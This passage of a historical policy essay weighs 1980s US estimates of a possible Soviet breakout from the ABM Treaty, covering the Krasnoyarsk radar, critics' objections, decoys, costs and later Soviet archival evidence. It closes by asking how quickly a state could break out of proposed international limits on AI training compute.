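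Holmes offered this as a hypothetical and cited no evidence that such warehouses existed. He relied on the existing radars, the open production lines, and Gates and Gershwin's testimony that the Soviet Union could protect key targets by the early 1990s. In his conclusion, he dropped the "what if" and wrote that the Soviet Union could now break out much faster than the United States could respond.

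A hidden stockpile of engagement radars would have shortened a breakout, but the Soviet Union would still have had to build the sites. In the earlier illustration with 150 sites, producing the radars took five years and building the sites took three. With enough radars already stockpiled, the breakout would take three years, and satellites could photograph the construction. If the United States recognized the new sites after six months, it would have two and a half years of warning. The Soviet Union could shorten that warning by training more crews, but the United States might notice the training.

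The scenario is also hard to disprove. Satellites can't photograph the inside of a warehouse, so analysts might find no evidence of the stockpile even if it existed.

Holmes wanted the United States to start work on a defense at Grand Forks, where the treaty allowed it one. He proposed 100 launchers for a new non-nuclear interceptor, beginning in 1993, at a cost of $3.5 billion. A footnote credits Lockheed for information on the proposal. With one interceptor each, the launchers could have stopped at most 100 of the more than 8,000 warheads that Soviet long-range missiles carried, by the Pentagon and State Department's count. Holmes called the site a down payment on a larger system, which is a better argument for building it than its value against a breakout.

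Heritage was still making the case three years later, when Fisher (1989) estimated in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* that the Soviet Union could build a nationwide defense in about two years. He relied on 1988 press reports that a breakout was under way. He cited the danger to argue against further cuts to SDI's budget, but he also recommended penetration aids, more bombers and more cruise missiles.

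### What the public versions left out

Weinberger and Shultz's readers could learn a great deal about Soviet equipment but much less about how American analysts judged it.

| Question | Classified estimates | Public case |
|---|---|---|
| When could a widespread defense be in place? | Late 1980s or early 1990s, if some preparations had already begun (1985) | Early 1990s, without that condition (the 1985 booklet) |
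| How likely was a breakout in the 1980s? | About 10 to 30 percent (1982); roughly 10 percent (1986) | No number |
| Could the existing large radars manage the battle? | Agencies disagreed | Radars "appear to be designed" to support a widespread defense (*Soviet Military Power*, 1985) |
| How well would the defense work? | Major uncertainties; radars open to attack and blackout | It could weaken the American deterrent |

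The most important omission was the probability. "May be preparing" could mean a 10 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, and few people who read that the evidence was "ominous" would have guessed the lower figure. Leaving out the condition on the date mattered less, but it made a breakout sound closer than it did in the agencies' own estimates.

The dissents would have been awkward to include anyway. An NIE has a place for them, but the compliance reports give the findings of "the U.S. Government" as a whole. That format suits a legal complaint against another country but conveys the analysts' uncertainty poorly.

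The clearest overstatement is the claim that the radars were designed for a widespread defense. Even the DIA and Army intelligence had argued in 1982 only that the radars were good enough for one. Their design fit early warning much better. The Pentagon's public position was closest to that of the DIA, its own intelligence agency.

At least once, though, the secret version was more alarming than the public one. Gertz (1986) reported in *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* that the secret version of the December 1985 compliance report listed ten major violations, one more than the public version sent to Congress.

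### Why officials stressed capability

Officials had sound reasons to care about what the Soviet Union could do, whatever it intended. One reason was legal, since the treaty's ban on a "base" for a nationwide defense and its rules on radars applied regardless of a country's plans.

Another reason was the size of the potential harm. Reagan told Congress that a Soviet nationwide defense could erode the American deterrent, and Hoffman thought that a defense on only one side would be disastrous. Hoffman also wanted the United States to be ready beforehand. A government that waits for proof of a decision to break out may use up the time it needs to respond.

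Officials also made claims about Soviet intentions, as well as capabilities. Weinberger and Shultz's booklet quotes a Soviet military text that called for an "invincible system" to defend the whole country. The text was first published in 1962, ten years before the treaty. The booklet also quotes the Soviet defense minister telling his colleagues in 1972 that the treaty didn't limit research on missile defense. He was largely right, and the United States relied on the same freedom for SDI.

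Reports that stressed Soviet capability also needed to estimate how likely a breakout was. A severe but unlikely threat can justify some preparation, but how much to spend depends on the odds. A countermeasure that would prevent the same harm in either case is worth five times as much against a 50 percent danger as against a 10 percent one. Congress was deciding how much to spend on SDI, and the public reports gave it no way to tell whether the danger was closer to 10 percent or 50 percent.

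## Why did critics think the danger was exaggerated, and what was the answer to them?

Several people who had helped make American nuclear policy thought the administration was exaggerating the danger. In 1984 McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of the ABM Treaty, called the Krasnoyarsk radar "of only marginal importance" to any large-scale breakout. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, said in 1985 that it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place and no great threat to American security.

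Private groups such as the Arms Control Association, which campaigned for the treaty, argued the case in more detail. In *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the Federation of American Scientists judged that the radar would add very little to the Soviet ability to break out. The radar would also take years to finish, which left plenty of time to negotiate. The federation thought the radar was meant to help attack satellites. That was probably wrong, since later evidence pointed to early warning, but the judgment about breakout didn't depend on that view.

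Most of these critics wanted to protect the treaty from SDI, so they had as much reason to understate the danger as SDI's supporters had to exaggerate it.

Critics argued that a nationwide defense would take longer to build than officials suggested, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to try, and that the defense would matter less than people feared. The debate often treated these claims as one, but evidence for one may not support the others. Even if American decoys could defeat a Soviet defense, for example, the Soviet Union might still be able to build it quickly. People could also accept one claim and reject another. The Federation of American Scientists saw no sign of a breakout but thought that an unrestricted Soviet missile defense could threaten even America's submarine missiles.

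### No sign of mass production

A nationwide defense would have needed thousands of interceptors and probably more than a hundred engagement radars. Critics pointed out that nobody had seen the Soviet Union making either in such numbers. American analysts had observed only three Flat Twin radars and three Pawn Shops, smaller radars in van-sized containers that guided the interceptors. All six were at test ranges. According to *Defense Dept. Is Rebuffed on Soviet ABM Threat* (Gordon, 1987), only four of these movable radars remained at the start of 1987, and the Soviet Union had dismantled several of those by March. In 1988 a Pentagon spokesman said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ABM radars or interceptors beyond what the Moscow defense required.

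Critics could be answered that production might go unseen because factories work indoors. In the 1982 estimate by the CIA and its partners, the DIA argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have taken development so far without also planning how to produce the equipment. The DIA added that some components of the movable system resembled those being installed at Moscow, so at least part of the production base already existed.

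How much the lack of evidence should reassure anyone depends on how likely analysts were to notice mass production if it was happening. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent chance that it is. If analysts would have an even chance of noticing, finding nothing cuts the figure roughly in half:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.053, or about 5 percent

If they would have a one in ten chance of noticing, the figure falls only from 10 percent to 9. The possibility of hidden production is therefore a fair reply, but it shows only that the critics' evidence was weak, not that the production existed.

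The spokesman also said there was no evidence of tests linking Flat Twin or Pawn Shop with the Pechora-class radars. This objection is harder to answer, because such tests are harder to hide than a radar in a factory. Crews have to switch the radar on, and a realistic test also needs a missile to track. Without such tests, the Soviet Union would have been gambling that its large radars could pass data to the small ones quickly and accurately enough. It had taken similar risks before, though. The CIA and its partners noted in 1982 that the Soviet Union had started deploying earlier ABM systems before it finished testing them.

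The Federation of American Scientists looked for a different sign of a breakout, the construction of radars better suited to battle management than Krasnoyarsk, and found none. That is reassuring only if the Soviet Union needed such radars, and the DIA and Army intelligence thought it didn't.

### Could a crash program have gone that fast?

The Soviet Union took eleven or twelve years to modernize a defense of 100 launchers, which works out to eight or nine a year. Critics doubted that it could build thousands of launchers in a decade or less.

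American intelligence had also overestimated Soviet missile defense before. In early estimates from the 1960s, analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would deploy thousands of launchers across the country for Galosh, the interceptor it was then installing around Moscow. The Soviets appear to have planned eight Galosh complexes there, with 16 launchers each. Work slowed in 1968, and they completed only four complexes, with 64 launchers in total.

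The best reply was that the movable system was designed to be deployed quickly. In 1975 Soviet crews took apart a Flat Twin radar at the Sary-Shagan test range and moved it to the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast, within months, whereas most earlier ABM radars had taken years to build. The slow work at Moscow is also a poor guide to what Soviet industry could do when something had priority. The Soviet Union had more than 9,000 missile launchers and about 10,000 radars for defense against bombers and cruise missiles.

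But moving one radar shows only that a crew can set up a site quickly, not that a factory can make radars quickly, and radar production limited the 1982 timetables even more than large radars did. The Soviet Union also seems to have lost interest in Flat Twin. American analysts first saw it in 1971 and expected it to join the new Moscow defense, but it never did. By the late 1980s, a country planning a quick breakout would have had to restart production of a radar almost twenty years old or wait for a new one.

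The air-defense network also shows that counting launchers can overstate how well a defense would work. In 1983 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Congress that 90 percent of American cruise missiles could get through the network.

The administration worried that the newest air-defense missile, the SA-12, could fill gaps in a missile defense. Gordon quoted a government expert who said that it had hit a short-range ballistic missile about once in 20 attempts. At that rate, the defenders would have to fire 14 missiles for a slightly better than even chance of one hit:

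1 − 0.95^14 = 0.51

The SA-12 was still in testing and could have improved, but intercepting American long-range missiles would have been harder than its tests. The fastest ballistic missile it had faced flew only half as fast as the slowest of them.

The critics had a strong case that the shortest timetables were too fast, but a weaker case against the middle ones, which already allowed eight to ten years for 2,000 launchers.

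### Decoys, chaff and maneuvering warheads

Critics also argued that the United States could defeat a nationwide defense for much less than the defense would cost. The United States had been developing penetration aids, devices that help warheads get past a defense, for about thirty years.

A radar is easiest to fool in space, where a heavy warhead and a foil balloon follow the same path because there is no air to slow them. The attacker can inflate a balloon around each warhead and release dozens of identical empty ones alongside it, so the radar has to track them all. Chaff is made of thousands of hair-thin wires, each of which can reflect as much radar energy as a warhead, and a cloud of it can hide whatever is inside. Jammers drown out the radar echo with their own signal. They can be small because their signal travels only one way, while the radar's has to reach the warhead and come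 back.

Most of these tricks stop working when the warheads reenter the atmosphere, because the air slows balloons and chaff much more than warheads. Engineers therefore developed heavier, streamlined decoys with small rockets to keep up their speed, and others that transmit false echoes to look bigger than they are. But if a decoy has to be nearly as heavy as a warhead, the attacker might as well carry another warhead, an idea that helped lead to multiple-warhead missiles.

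A maneuvering warhead uses fins or other surfaces to change course as it falls. The defender must either fire several interceptors to cover its possible paths or build one agile enough to chase it. In 1982 the CIA and its partners agreed that a good defense would need more than one interceptor for each of these warheads.

Lawrence Woodruff, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave critics their best official evidence. In 1987 he told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon believed it could penetrate the Moscow defense with "a small number of Minuteman missiles" carrying effective chaff and decoys. If the Soviet Union built larger or more advanced defenses, he said, the United States had newer penetration aids to counter them, including maneuvering warheads and two kinds of advanced decoy.

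The usual reply was that the United States might be retaliating after a Soviet first strike. The CIA and its partners expected fewer warheads to arrive in that case, and more slowly, so the defense would stop a larger share of them. The Heritage Foundation went further and warned that much of the surviving force would not get through.

Whether this reply succeeds depends mostly on the decoys. Suppose that 500 American warheads survive a first strike and head for the Soviet Union, where 2,000 interceptors can reach them. Each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying what it is fired at, independently of the others. Without decoys, the defense can fire four interceptors at each warhead, and almost nothing gets through:

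500 × 0.3^4 = 4 warheads

Now suppose that nine balloons accompany each warhead and the radars can't tell the difference. The defense faces 5,000 objects and can fire at only 40 percent of them:

500 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 360 warheads

A first strike reduces the number of warheads, but each surviving missile still carries its own decoys. If poor coordination spreads the arrival of warheads and decoys over several hours, this eases the load on the radars and computers, but the defender still runs out of interceptors.

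The example favors the defense by assuming that every interceptor can reach every warhead, which wouldn't be true of a defense spread across the Soviet Union. It also favors the attacker by assuming that the decoys work perfectly. A nuclear interceptor might destroy several balloons at once unless the attacker spread them out. The defense could also hold its short-range interceptors until the air stripped the balloons away, though each interceptor would then protect only a small area. The agencies disagreed about whether Soviet radars could distinguish warheads from decoys, but all expected a new large radar under development to do it better.

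Even decoys that had passed their tests might not be deployed on missiles. By 1988 the Pentagon had already cut a program of penetration aids for Minuteman, and Bush, then running for president, named the same program as one he would cut. For the 1991 budget year, his administration requested about $100 million for the main research program on penetration aids, 2 percent of what it requested for SDI research.

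The United States had not bought certain countermeasures, and critics took this as a sign that officials weren't really worried about a Soviet breakout. That is a reasonable inference, but not having them also weakens the critics' case that the danger was exaggerated. The countermeasures would have taken time to produce and install, so the United States might not have had them ready if a breakout had come.

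In written answers after the 1985 Senate hearing, which are in the record that Gershwin later circulated, Gates said that designers have to tailor a countermeasure to a particular defense and that none is likely to be totally effective. He was discussing Soviet countermeasures to SDI, but American designers faced the same problem. They still had an advantage, because the Soviet Union would have been deploying fairly old and familiar kinds of radars and interceptors.

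The critics' argument is weakest for submarine missiles. These were the American weapons most likely to survive a first strike, and the CIA and its partners thought a nationwide defense would probably work better against them than against missiles launched from the United States, if Soviet radars covered the directions they came from. The Federation of American Scientists, warning against abandoning the treaty, also said that submarine missiles were slower and so easier to intercept.

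Decoys give good reason to doubt that a Soviet defense could have stopped a retaliatory strike, but less reason to think that American planners could have ignored the defense.

### Could the Soviet Union have paid for it?

By 1990 the Soviet economy was in serious trouble. Critics doubted that the country's leaders would divert tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to a missile defense, especially if the United States could respond more cheaply with decoys and extra warheads.

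Past spending also suggested that missile defense had not been a priority. Reagan had compared the whole Soviet strategic defense budget with spending on SDI, but most of the Soviet money went to air defense. In 1987 the CIA told Congress that the Soviet Union had spent an estimated $150 billion on strategic defense over ten years, of which only $6 billion, or 4 percent, went to missile defense. Neither figure included research and development, where the Soviet effort was substantial.

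The standard reply came from the 1982 estimate, in which the CIA and its partners concluded that cost would not deter Soviet leaders who thought the defense was necessary. Figures from the 1985 hearing make the burden look bearable. The written answers that Gershwin circulated projected that Soviet spending on strategic forces would grow by 5 to 7 percent a year, or by 7 to 10 percent if the Soviet Union deployed a nationwide defense between 1985 and 1990. Taking the middle of each range, spending would be about 12 percent higher after five years with the defense than without it:

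1.085^5 / 1.06^5 = 1.12

Total military spending would grow by about 4 percent a year, compared with 3 to 4 percent otherwise.

However, the reply assumes that Soviet leaders had already decided they needed the defense, and its cost would have influenced that decision. The CIA and its partners themselves listed the commitment of resources among the reasons Soviet leaders might hold back, since the money would probably come from other military programs. They were writing in the last weeks of Brezhnev's rule. Five years later, the CIA's economists estimated that the defense would cost about 50 billion rubles to buy, and they were much less sure that the country could afford it.

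Cost is therefore a strong argument that a breakout was unlikely, and it became stronger during the decade. It is a weaker argument that a breakout would have been slow, because a government willing to accept the cost could still have built the defense quickly.

### What officials conceded

Officials conceded the most to critics on how likely a nationwide defense was. In June 1985 The Washington Times reported that the intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union was likely to deploy a nationwide mobile defense in 1986. Gershwin told the Senate that the agencies had never made that estimate. The written answers from the hearing add that there was "no direct evidence" that the Soviet Union intended to exceed the treaty's limit of 100 launchers. But they also stress that it had the potential to do so and that Krasnoyarsk was a violation.

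Early in 1987 the Pentagon wanted the administration's annual compliance report to declare that the Soviet Union was moving toward a nationwide defense. Its evidence included the three new radars on the western border. Experts at the CIA and the State Department disputed the claim, and the White House refused to include it, according to Gordon. The officials he spoke to said the intelligence case wasn't strong and earlier reports had overstated some concerns. One was that ABM launchers could be reloaded quickly, a concern based on a 1983 drill that the Soviet Union had not repeated.

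In 1988, press reports claimed that a breakout had already begun. General Robert Herres, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that the reports were "erroneous" and that the Defense Department was not predicting a breakout. Fisher still relied on such reports in 1989.

By then officials were becoming less worried. In 1989 Paul Wolfowitz, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told Congress that a breakout was "unlikely" for at least five years. Herres said that year that there were more and more signs the Soviet economy wasn't ready for an arms race in defensive technology. Admiral William Crowe, recently retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 1990 that the Soviet Union had not been doing as much on missile defense as Americans had thought, and that much of the publicity had been misleading.

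These statements fit the classified estimates, which in 1986 had put the chance of a breakout in the 1980s at roughly 10 percent. Critics were therefore fair to say that officials exaggerated the probability in the public campaign, but the charge is much less fair to the intelligence agencies.

The denials also did not settle how fast a breakout could go if Soviet leaders changed their minds. A country that has not begun a breakout may still be able to carry one out suddenly, and the Pentagon still warned of that possibility in its secret paper of late 1988.

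In 1988 the SDI Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the American program, made the most important concession on the timetable. It estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a nationwide defense with thousands of interceptors until after 2000, even if the treaty ended immediately. The estimate is more believable because an earlier date would have helped the office argue for its budget.

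But the new date mostly reflects six years without a Soviet decision to build and the choice of a large defense as the example, rather than a retreat from the 1982 timetables. If those timetables start in 1988 instead, Force B finishes the 3,500-launcher defense between 2001 and 2005, which matches the SDI Organization's estimate, and the 2,000-launcher defense between 1996 and 1998. Only Force C, the fastest schedule, finishes the larger defense before 2000, in 1997.

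Officials conceded less about the consequences of a breakout. Besides Woodruff's testimony, the clearest admission was the Pentagon's statement in the 1989 edition of *Soviet Military Power* that the new Moscow defense had "major weaknesses." An attacker could overwhelm its 100 interceptors or disable its one main radar. A nationwide defense would have been harder to overwhelm because it would have had many more interceptors, but it would still have depended on a few vulnerable large radars.

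A defense that would have failed in war could still have been expensive for the United States in peacetime. Weinberger told Reagan in 1985 that even a probable Soviet nationwide defense would require more American offensive forces, and ones better able to penetrate it. The treaty's supporters would have found this hard to dispute, since McNamara's original case for limiting defenses was that each side would respond to the other's defenses by adding offensive forces.

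## What did the Soviet Union in fact do, and what does that show about the estimates?

The Soviet Union never began a nationwide missile defense. When it broke up in 1991, it had only the permitted system around Moscow, and crews there were still installing the interceptors. It stopped work on the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987, and by early 1989 it had got rid of four of the six movable radars that American analysts had seen, leaving one Flat Twin at each of its two test ranges.

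### From bargaining chip to admission

In October 1985 Soviet negotiators offered to stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States gave up its early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales Moor, in England. The Reagan administration insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar without conditions. In October 1987, a month after the American visitors toured the site, Mikhail Gorbachev halted construction anyway.

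In July 1988 Soviet negotiators offered to remove the Krasnoyarsk radar's equipment if the United States accepted a strict reading of the treaty, which would have limited SDI tests. In September Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international center for space research. American negotiators still wanted both the radar and the radar parts at Gomel dismantled, the aim Reagan had approved in *National Security Decision Directive 313*.

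The Soviet Union conceded on Gomel first. It let American inspectors examine the parts in December 1987, offered the next October to destroy them, and did so that winter. In September 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar completely and without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was, "to put it bluntly, a violation of the ABM Treaty." By February 1990 crews had not begun taking it apart, though a large crane had reportedly arrived. Podvig lists the radar as dismantled in his 2002 inventory.

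At least one Soviet official had conceded the violation almost three years before Shevardnadze did. Vitaly Katayev was an engineer from a missile design bureau who became deputy chief of the Communist Party's department for defense industries, according to Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*. In a reference note dated December 24, 1986, he wrote that building the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward, across Soviet territory (Katayev 1986). He added that Soviet officials had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that the Americans disputed this.

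Katayev was responding to the speech Gates had given in California a month earlier. His note is better evidence than Shevardnadze's speech because he was writing for colleagues and had no foreign audience to impress.

### Why build it inland?

Katayev wrote that the radar was meant to cover the northeast, from which American missiles might come. Podvig traces it to a plan for the early-warning network that the Soviet government approved in September 1979. The plan included new radars at Sary-Shagan, at Mishelevka near Irkutsk, and at the site near Krasnoyarsk. By the time the Americans found the Krasnoyarsk radar, the government had therefore been committed to it for nearly four years, and crews had been working there for about half that time.

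Histories written since the Soviet collapse attribute the Krasnoyarsk radar's location to cost. The radar's developers reportedly recommended Norilsk, in the Arctic, and Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia. The Defense Ministry overruled them because one radar near Krasnoyarsk could do the work of the two at those more remote sites, and the region already had railways and electric power. American intelligence officials had guessed much the same in 1985.

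Russia's later behavior supports this explanation. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002, so Russia could put its next generation of early-warning radars anywhere. It put one less than 100 kilometers from the old site, going by the coordinates in *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014). The area evidently suits an early-warning radar even when nobody is planning a nationwide missile defense.

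Yakutsk is hundreds of kilometers from any coast or foreign border, so it is hard to see how a radar there would have satisfied the treaty either. It is also unclear why the Soviet Union took a large diplomatic risk for a small military gain. The gap in coverage wasn't urgent. Podvig points out that the only American missiles that could exploit it were on Trident submarines in the Pacific, and they weren't accurate enough to destroy missile silos in a surprise attack.

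Many Soviet officials later called the radar a mistake and said that top leaders hadn't fully understood what it meant for the treaty. That may be true of some leaders, but Podvig thinks the Soviet Union hoped to avoid trouble by classifying the radar as a space tracker, so someone had noticed the treaty problem. The false label is evidence of bad faith about the treaty, but much weaker evidence of a planned breakout, because the Soviet Union would have had just as much reason to mislabel an early-warning radar built where the treaty prohibited it.

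### Did Soviet planners consider a nationwide defense?

Podvig reports that the Soviet Union worked until 1967 on a national missile defense using the same technology as the first Moscow defense, and then on several projects to protect missile fields. It gave up the national system five years before it signed the ABM Treaty.

For the 1980s, the best evidence comes from Katayev's papers, now at the Hoover Institution. Podvig used them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct the Soviet response to SDI. The closest thing he found to a plan for a wider defense was a system, first approved in 1978, to protect the "main administrative centers and military objects." That defense would almost certainly have needed more than the one site the treaty allowed.

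Podvig (2013) identifies this system as a distant project called A-1035, while his later article identifies it as A-235, the planned successor to the new Moscow defense. Both were still being designed in 1985. By Soviet estimates, the new Moscow defense was supposed to stop up to 35 Pershing II missiles, the medium-range American missiles then in Europe, and A-235 was supposed to stop up to 80. A defense on that scale would have been little use against thousands of warheads.

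On July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved a much broader research and development program. It was meant "to create by 1995 a technical and technological base" in case a multilayered defense, on the ground and in space, became necessary. Podvig stresses that the leadership did not commit to deploying anything.

One project in the program, S-550, looks a lot like what the American agencies had feared. It was a movable, short-range missile defense meant to protect "objects of special importance." Its designers were supposed to begin flight tests in 1990 and have it ready to deploy in 1992. It continued the work of S-225, an older project that had included the Flat Twin radar and that the Soviet Union had ended in the early 1980s. S-550 isn't among the three projects that Podvig says reached flight tests by 1990.

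The American charge that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a nationwide defense therefore had some basis. The Soviet government was funding research to give itself that option, but the research had a ten-year horizon, as SDI did, and the decision came five months after Reagan first told Congress about the preparations. Most of the projects were older than the decision. Podvig found that the defense industry had used SDI as an opportunity to advance work it was already doing. To that extent, Fisher was right in 1989 that Soviet work on strategic defense had begun long before SDI.

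Soviet interest in missile defense faded in 1987. According to Podvig, the military's requirements for future defenses turned out to be technically unrealistic. The coming agreement to eliminate medium-range missiles also removed much of the Moscow systems' purpose. Soviet leaders turned instead to ways of defeating an American defense, which were far cheaper. One package of anti-satellite weapons would have cost about 5 percent as much as the program of ground-based defenses.

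The General Staff may have had contingency plans that aren't in Katayev's papers, which are only one official's collection. But a breakout would have required factories to produce thousands of interceptors and well over a hundred radars. Katayev's department oversaw the defense industry, so preparations on that scale would probably have left some trace in his files.

### Were the odds right?

In 1982 the CIA and the other agencies put the chance of a breakout during the 1980s at about 10 to 30 percent. There was no breakout, which is what they thought most likely. But a single outcome is a poor test of a probability. Compare a forecaster who says 5 percent with one who says 30. The first gave a 95 percent chance to what happened and the second gave it 70 percent. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the first only slightly more:

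0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58, or 58 percent

About ten independent cases like this one, all without a breakout, would favor the first forecaster by 20 to 1, but there is only one.

The Soviet decisions are better evidence about the estimates than the outcome is. Even the defense industry's ambitious 1985 program set 1995 as the target for having the technical base for a layered defense. That suggests the true odds for the 1980s were near the bottom of the agencies' range or below it, where Army intelligence had put them from the start.

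The agencies' 1986 revision looks even more accurate. They cut the odds to roughly 10 percent and thought a nationwide defense was more likely to start in the early to mid-1990s, with new equipment. They wrote this nine months after the secret decision in Moscow, and it closely matches the Soviet schedule. The DIA's argument that Soviet leaders didn't need to wait looks less accurate.

By December 1988 the CIA and its partners thought a widespread deployment beyond the treaty's limits was unlikely through at least the mid-1990s. In an estimate written soon afterward and reprinted in the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, they thought it highly likely that Soviet leaders would shift more investment from defense to the civilian economy during the 1991–95 five-year plan. The CIA's economists had identified that plan as the first in which a big missile defense program was likely to start.

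Although the odds of a breakout were low, Podvig thinks there was a real prospect that the Soviet defense industry would deploy some of its systems, and that political leaders weren't confident they could control the industry. His evidence only partly supports the critics who said the Soviet Union couldn't afford a breakout, because moving resources to the civilian economy didn't become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after Soviet leaders had made the main decisions about SDI.

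### Was the timetable right?

The 1982 timetables started from a decision to build a nationwide defense, which the Soviet Union never made, so they cannot be tested directly. The nearest test is how long the Moscow defense took to build.

In 1985 the agencies expected the system to be complete in about 1987, but by December 1988 they expected 1989. The Soviet military accepted the system in December 1989, but only for what it called experimental service. Podvig reports that crews began deploying the interceptors in 1990 and didn't finish until 1992. The agencies had expected the work remaining in 1985 to take about two years, but it took nearly five to reach experimental service and about seven to finish deploying the interceptors.

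Pechora had also taken about twice as long as Soviet planners intended. If Force B, the middle timetable for 2,000 launchers, had slipped as badly, it would have taken sixteen to twenty years instead of eight to ten, and the defense would have been finished between 1998 and 2002. The comparison is crude because the Moscow system lost its priority after 1987, and a government in the middle of a breakout would presumably have pushed harder.

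A more basic problem is that the agencies built their timetables around aboveground launchers that crews could set up quickly with Flat Twin radars, and the Soviet Union ended that project at about the time the agencies were writing. An order in 1982 to break out might have saved the project. By 1985 the natural replacement was S-550, which wouldn't be ready until 1992 even if it stayed on schedule.

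In Force B, the Soviet Union needs five to seven years to get from the first extra launchers to 2,000. Starting that clock in 1992 gives:

1992 + 5 = 1997, or 1992 + 7 = 1999

Even the fastest timetable, Force C, would have taken until 1995. In their 1985 and 1986 estimates, the agencies gave dates in the late 1980s or early 1990s, if some preparations had already begun. Nothing in Podvig's account suggests that those preparations included a stockpile of Flat Twins.

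Both faster timetables also relied on the large radars the Soviet Union had or was building. The radars at Sary-Shagan and Mishelevka were under construction by 1983 and still unfinished when the country broke up, so the defense would have had to rely more on the older Hen House radars.

The estimated dates were therefore probably too early, and increasingly so as the decade went on. How much too early depends on what Soviet industry could have done in an emergency, which was never tested.

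### Were they right about the radars?

The photo-interpreters and the CIA were right that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar. Katayev's note confirms its purpose and the direction it faced. The lawyers were also right that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, whatever its military value.

The dispute over whether the border radars could have managed a nationwide battle is harder to settle, because the Soviet Union never tried to use them that way. The DIA was right that early warning and missile defense were closely connected. Podvig thinks the main job of the first Hen House radars was probably to support missile defenses, and Soviet designers meant the later network to work with the system around Moscow. But Yuri Votintsev, the Soviet general whose memoirs Podvig uses, recalled serious problems making the first early-warning radars and the Moscow system compatible.

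That counts against the view that the border radars were good enough. If Soviet engineers had trouble connecting two early-warning radars to one defense that was designed to use such data, they would have found it harder to connect a whole network to well over a hundred new sites. But they might have solved the problem by the 1980s.

More photographs wouldn't have ended this argument. The CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* explains that disputes about Soviet missiles in the 1960s arose mainly because analysts had more data, and so more to interpret differently. The same thing happened with the radars. By 1984 the agencies agreed on where the Krasnoyarsk radar was and which way it faced, but they still disagreed about what radars like it could do in a war.

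### Did the treaty and American pressure prevent a breakout?

If American pressure made a breakout less likely, the fact that none happened can't be held against the people who warned of one. Suppose the chance of a breakout was 30 percent if the United States did nothing, and American pressure cut it to 10 percent. The most likely result would still have been no breakout, and the 30 percent estimate would have looked exaggerated even if it was correct.

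Some evidence supports this view. The Soviet Union wanted the radar at Krasnoyarsk but stopped work on it four years after the United States first challenged it, and got nothing in return. The Bush administration later partly credited the nearly unanimous votes in Congress. Podvig also argues that Soviet leaders wanted limits on missile defense partly to restrain their own defense industry, which they had trouble refusing while the United States was building up SDI.

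He gives an example from space weapons. In February 1987 the Soviet Union was preparing to launch Skif-DM, a test spacecraft for an anti-satellite laser. Tests in space had become a central issue in the arms talks, and a state commission canceled the experiments in which the spacecraft would have released and tracked targets. By September all work on Skif-DM's successor had stopped.

But the treaty can't explain the decision to drop the national system, which was made in 1967, before the treaty was signed. The movable system that most worried American analysts also seems to have ended before the Reagan administration began making its charges publicly in 1984, and Podvig doesn't attribute that to the treaty. SDI, the most expensive form of American pressure, was partly counterproductive, since it helped Soviet industry win approval for the July 1985 program.

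Negotiation probably did more good after 1985, when it gave Soviet leaders a reason to let that program decline. It is hard to argue that American pressure stopped a breakout before then, because the Soviet Union was ending work on the equipment it would have needed for a quick one.

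## How long would a state need to break out of an international limit on AI?

Even by the shortest US estimate, the Soviet Union would have needed six years to build a nationwide missile defense. A country breaking out of a limit on AI might need only months, because it may already own the hardware. The time needed depends on what it starts with and how far it wants to exceed the limit.

### What the proposed limits would restrict

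Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting it, and they measure this work in operations, each a single arithmetic step. Many proposals would cap the number of operations used in training because it is fairly easy to define and measure.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to more powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Developers already exceed this cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes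 a similar threshold, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button."

Another idea is a pause, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan (2026) summarizes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, stop developing more capable AI in 2035, when it has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040.

Other proposals would ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does this in its first article, and also caps training because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a superintelligence. Any of these limits would require governments to check how others use their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors inside data centers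 can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet.

No binding international limit on AI appears to be in force as of early December 2026. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it is a body for cooperation rather than for limiting AI (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). In September, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, but it does not compel them to do anything, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In October, campaigners were still demanding an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

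Estimates of breakout time are therefore about agreements that don't exist yet. As with missile defense, they also depend on what counts as a useful capability. A country would gain little by exceeding a cap of 10^24 training operations, since many existing models were trained with more. A government would presumably break out to get something its rivals lacked, and nobody can say in advance how much training that would take.

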